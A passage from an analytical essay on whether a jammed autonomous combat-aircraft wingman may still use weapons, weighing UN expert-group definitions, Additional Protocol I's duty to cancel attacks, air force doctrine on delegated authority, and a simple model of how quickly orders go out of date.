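The December draft is only a rough guide to that report. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. One change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original, according to another United Nations transcript, but accepted the new order because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye's statement, made hours before the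 group adopted the report, still refers to a paragraph about mission parameters, so some version of that rule probably survived.

The chair also explained what the group meant by a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it is a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people give only a category and the system finds the members, the system counts as autonomous.

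This definition is close to the American one, but it expressly includes people who plan the attack. A planner who marks a particular missile battery before take-off would therefore seem to have selected it, whereas the US directive leaves unclear whether that counts as selection.

The UN reading is also broader because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. A wingman that can choose its own targets could count as an autonomous weapon even if choosing targets was never its main job.

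None of this is legally binding yet. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in October. Until a treaty exists, the legality of a jammed wingman's attack depends on the existing laws of war.

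### How far a wingman resembles a human pilot

Prior delegation looks most plausible when the machine is compared with a human wingman. Jamming cuts off human pilots too, and air forces still expect them to carry out their briefed tasks, including using weapons if the rules allow it. If a flight leader's authority extends to a pilot who can't hear the radio, it might seem to extend to a machine with the same briefing.

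But a flight leader relies on the pilot's judgement to fill gaps in the briefing. Browne, Harp and colleagues, Air Force officers with long experience of fighters and remotely piloted aircraft, write in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025) that cockpit displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or tracks where there is no aircraft. A pilot who realises they don't understand the situation can look for more information and try something new to reduce the risk.

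Suppose the order is to attack any enemy bomber that crosses a certain line. A bomber crosses it slowly, with its wheels down and two friendly fighters beside it. A human would suspect that the crew was defecting. The software would detect a bomber crossing the line and fire unless someone had written a rule for wheels, speed or escorts.

Browne and colleagues are pessimistic about autonomous combat aircraft in general, partly because of how self-driving cars were performing in 2024, and that part of their argument may be out of date. Designers can also program a wingman to hold fire when its software's confidence is low. This would help in the bomber example only if the software detected that the scene was unusual, and software is worst at estimating its own uncertainty in unfamiliar conditions.

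A human pilot can also refuse an order, and must refuse one that is clearly unlawful. A machine can be programmed not to fire when a condition isn't met, but only if somebody thought of the condition. A pilot who commits a crime can also stand trial, and a machine can't. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Frank Kendall, a former human rights lawyer who was then Secretary of the Air Force, asks whether to hold the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command responsible. He calls for a discussion of how to do it. The UN draft states that people can't transfer responsibility to machines, but it doesn't rule out any of Kendall's candidates.

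A person in the cockpit improves the chance that someone will notice a mistake, and gives investigators someone to question, but doesn't guarantee a correct decision or a punishment. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had working radios, an airborne radar crew to consult and a close look at the helicopters. No court convicted anyone over the shootdown.

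The comparison therefore works for parts of the briefing that need little interpretation, such as where to patrol and when to leave, but works badly for weapons use, which the briefing leaves mostly to the pilot's judgment.

### How far a wingman resembles a missile

A missile needs no such discretion. The pilot often cannot stop it after launch, yet everyone treats the attack as the pilot's act. A jammed wingman might likewise count as a weapon the pilot has already launched, although it flies for longer and returns.

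A long flight without a datalink doesn't necessarily end the pilot's authority. An air-to-air missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 100 km in under two minutes, but a Tomahawk cruise missile needs more than an hour to travel 1,000 km. Early Tomahawks couldn't receive new orders in flight, and the officers who launched them remained responsible for where they landed.

That was acceptable because the order was narrow. An early Tomahawk flew to the fixed coordinates of a particular building that planners had studied. The patrol box in the earlier examples covers 1,800 square kilometres, and a wingman with permission to attack any intruder there could meet an enemy bomber, an airliner that has strayed off course or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It may also carry several missiles, so it can repeat a mistake.

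Israel's Harpy falls between the two. It is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area, listens for enemy radar and dives on one it detects. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of target but not the individual radar. The Harpy shows that at least one country has accepted this kind of delegation in a weapon, but not that the operator chose the target the way a pilot firing at one aircraft does.

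The missile comparison fits best when the pilot has approved an attack on one aircraft and the link fails before the wingman fires. The pilot has chosen the target, and the wingman only has to fly a little closer and launch. The comparison fits less well with each minute that passes, and hardly at all when the wingman has to find the target itself.

A wingman can also hold fire and bring its missiles home, whereas most missiles are lost if they give up an attack. Holding fire therefore wastes less, which weakens the case for attacking when there is doubt.

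### The duty to call off an attack

The strongest legal support for the power to revise is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Because the article allows suspension, a delay can be enough.

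Suppose a pilot tells a wingman at 14:00 to destroy a particular radar beside a road, and the link fails at 14:02. At 14:06 a reconnaissance drone films a column of refugees stopping next to the radar. The wingman is due to attack at 14:10.

| Who might stop the attack | Could they know about the refugees? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Yes, from the drone | Only over another link |
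| Controlling pilot | Yes, if headquarters passes on the news | No |
| Another pilot with authority and a working link | Yes, if headquarters passes on the news | Yes |
| The wingman | Only if its sensors and software recognise people | Yes |
| Planner and designers | Not at the time | Only through conditions they set beforehand |

The people who know about the refugees can't cancel the attack unless another pilot can reach the aircraft. The wingman could cancel it, but its camera may not detect the refugees. Even if it does, the wingman would have to weigh their lives against the value of the radar, which is a judgement the law expects of a person. A planner could avoid the need for that judgement with a blunt rule, such as cancelling the attack if anything moves within 500 metres of the radar, but the enemy could then protect the radar by driving a truck around it.

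Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must cancel the attack, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol interprets the duty as falling mainly on those who carry the attack out. In a crewed aircraft, that includes the pilot, who may see the refugees from the cockpit, but a jammed wingman has no one in that position.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel the attack. On that reading, the pilot in the example breaks no rule, because the pilot cannot cancel the attack, and apparently no one else breaks a rule at 14:06 either.

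A commander does not escape the duty altogether by choosing a weapon that nobody can call back, because Article 57(2)(a) also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions when choosing their weapons and methods. If they expect jamming, they have to plan for it. They could choose a target far from a road, have the approval expire at 14:05 or keep a second aircraft within radio range. Without a link, they have to carry out much of the duty before take-off.

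The US and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the ICRC considers the duty to do everything feasible to cancel such an attack part of customary law, which binds all states. The US manual also treats cancelling or suspending an attack as a possible precaution when new information arrives. Under Article 49(3), the protocol's detailed rules cover attacks from the air on targets on land but leave the separate rules on air combat largely untouched. For a shot at another aircraft, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. A wingman attacking radars on land is therefore under a clearer duty than one attacking fighters in the air, even though a shot at a fighter may put an airliner at risk.

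### Who made the choice

The pilot may have made only a small part of the decision to fire, even though people speak of the pilot delegating to the wingman. The table traces the choices behind an invented example in which a wingman on patrol loses its link at 14:04 and fires at an aircraft at 14:12. The US has not published who makes these choices for its CCAs.

| Choice | Who probably made it | When |
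|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft count as hostile | Commander who issued the rules of engagement | Days earlier |
| Where the patrol box lies and when the patrol ends | Mission planner | Hours earlier |
| How certain the software must be of a target's identity | Software designers, unless the planner changed it | Months or hours earlier |
| Whether permission to fire survives the loss of the link | Software designers, following the Air Force's requirements | Months earlier |
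| To send this wingman on this patrol | Pilot | Minutes earlier |

The pilot's choice comes last, looks the most like an order, and puts all the earlier choices into effect. If the plan contains 40 settings and the planner changes six, the other 34 keep the software's default values. The pilot then activates all 40 by tapping "patrol here" on a tablet, perhaps without having seen the one that keeps permission to fire valid for ten minutes after the link is lost.

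A pilot can inherit choices in other ways. If a second pilot takes control of the wingman, the first pilot's permissions may still be in force. A software update can change a default between flights. Even a visible setting may not help much, because a pilot told that a threshold is 0.9 still needs to know what the number measures and how often it is wrong.

It would be unfair to hold a pilot responsible for a choice they didn't know they were making, but the fact that each person made only part of the decision shouldn't excuse everyone. The GGE on LAWS draft addresses some of this by calling for interfaces that people can understand, training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do, and a responsible chain of human command. For a wingman, the minimum might be a line on the pilot's display that shows when each permission expires and what happens to it if the link fails. The pilot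 would have to accept or change those terms before sending the order.

Defaults also can't create authority that nobody had. Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) quotes the Air Force's warning that its leadership doctrine does not let subordinates make decisions "outside of their commander's legal authorities". If the rules of engagement require two independent sources to identify a target and the software accepts one by default, the default is an error, and a pilot can't make it lawful by activating it.

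### Authority that begins when communications fail

U.S. Air Force doctrine already provides for authority that depends on circumstances, which *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) calls "conditions-based". Authorised commanders approve this authority in plans, often for a limited time, so that subordinates can carry out the commander's intent. The publication recommends delegating more when communications are poor. For example, a theatre commander's plan might let the head of an air base choose among approved targets once contact with headquarters has been lost for two hours, until contact returns.

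This looks much like a wingman's contingency plan, but the doctrine delegates the authority to subordinate commanders, who have the staff and the ability to plan, carry out and assess operations. *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, an Air University article, likewise proposes "conditional authorities" for lower levels of command, but neither source describes giving such authority to a machine.

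Fighter pilots operate under a different arrangement, which the Air Force calls decentralised execution. The pilot who leads a large mission acts on the authority of the theatre's air commander, who keeps the responsibility and can change the mission's purpose. The pilot's authority over a wingman is therefore delegated. If an enemy shoots the pilot down, the air commander still holds the authority behind the pilot's order and is still responsible for it.

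Air Force doctrine criticizes the way commanders and subordinates have treated delegation in recent operations, as a series of contracts, "if this, then you can do that". It calls for giving people more latitude so that they can exploit opportunities nobody predicted. A wingman's contingency plan consists of such contracts. They may be safer for a machine that can't reliably tell when its instructions have stopped making sense, but if the Air Force relies on them, it can't claim that the wingman exercises the initiative its doctrine asks of people.

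The Marine Corps separates command from control more sharply. According to the Mitchell Institute (2026), its doctrine defines command as the authority and responsibility to make decisions, and control as the regulation of forces, which is always imperfect. It treats degraded communications as normal in war. In these terms, a pilot who loses the link loses control of the wingman but not command. This reasoning may not carry over to an autonomous wingman, because Marine doctrine can accept imperfect control only by expecting subordinates to have judgement.

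In an earlier paper, the Mitchell Institute (2023) proposed spreading control across more places to deal with lost contact between the people carrying out a mission and those controlling it. A later summary, the Mitchell Institute's *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, recommends letting subordinate commanders make decisions within the limits of the senior commander's intent. Both proposals would move authority to a person closer to the fight. For a wingman, the nearest equivalent would be a second fighter pilot with a working link and permission to take over. The doctrine offers little support for giving the software more freedom instead.

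### How quickly an order goes out of date

All three answers depend on how long an order stays right. A simple model gives a feel for it. Suppose a pilot orders a wingman to attack a marked radar, and that something relevant changes every 30 minutes on average. The radar might move, friendly troops might arrive or the two sides might agree to a ceasefire. If such changes occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance that none has happened after t minutes is:

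chance that the order is still valid = exp(−t/30)

This gives a 72% chance that the order is still valid after 10 minutes and a 51% chance after 20. The chance falls gradually, and by half an hour it is 37%. A commander who wanted to be 95% sure that the order was still valid would have to let it lapse after about a minute and a half.

The 30-minute figure and the variations in the table are invented. In the third column, the wingman detects half of the changes with its sensors and cancels the attack each time, so only undetected changes count. In the last column, changes happen three times as often.

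| Minutes since the order | Steady rate, no changes detected | Wingman detects half the changes | Changes three times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| 10 | 72% | 85% | 37% |
| 20 | 51% | 72% | 14% |
| 40 | 26% | 51% | 2% |

The last column may represent combat better than the first. An enemy often jams because something is about to happen, such as an attack or a withdrawal, so losing the link is a sign that the situation is changing. The model treats link loss and changes in the situation as unrelated.

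It also counts time from when the pilot gives the order. If the order relied on a satellite picture that was already 15 minutes old, the order had only a 61% chance of being valid when it was given, and that chance falls to 43% after another ten minutes.

An invalid order may not lead to a wrongful attack. The radar may have driven away, leaving the wingman with nothing to shoot at. Some changes are also temporary, as when a convoy passes the radar and moves on. The model also gives equal weight to changes that would waste a missile and changes that would lead to refugees being killed, though a commander would accept very different odds for each.

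Even with a working link, the pilot may not learn of a change in time to cancel the order, because the pilot is too busy to read a warning or headquarters doesn't send one. If the pilot learns of four changes in five and cancels the order in time, there is an 88% chance that no change goes uncaught in the first 20 minutes. In this example, losing the link reduces that chance to 51%. Comparing 51% with 100% instead of 88% would exaggerate the harm.

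Orders also go out of date at different rates. Conditions at a fixed command bunker might change in a relevant way only once a day, so an order to attack it would still be 99% likely to be valid after 20 minutes. Permission to fire at a jet in crowded airspace may be doubtful within one minute.

### Jamming as a way to control the wingman

Many officers would object that these limits favour the enemy, who could switch off a wingman just by jamming it. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick of the think tank CNAS, who took it "as a given" that American communications would fail in places.

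Kendall made a related argument about speed in December 2023, when he said, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose." He thought people could supervise the software but would lose if they tried to intervene, because human decisions cause delay even with a perfect link. He also supported human control over the use of force, according to Breaking Defense, and worried that China would accept fewer constraints.

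The objection is a good reason to build a wingman that stays useful under jamming, but the wingman can do that without choosing someone to kill, for example by patrolling or acting as a decoy. The objection justifies letting it release weapons only if its judgement about a new target is good enough without a person, and jamming doesn't make that any more likely.

Holding fire does carry a military disadvantage, though, as the earlier discussion of self-defence showed. The law allows for this, because a "feasible" precaution is one that is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Commanders can partly offset the disadvantage by approving individual targets before the link fails, with an expiry time suited to each, but the most dangerous target may be one that nobody knew about at the briefing.
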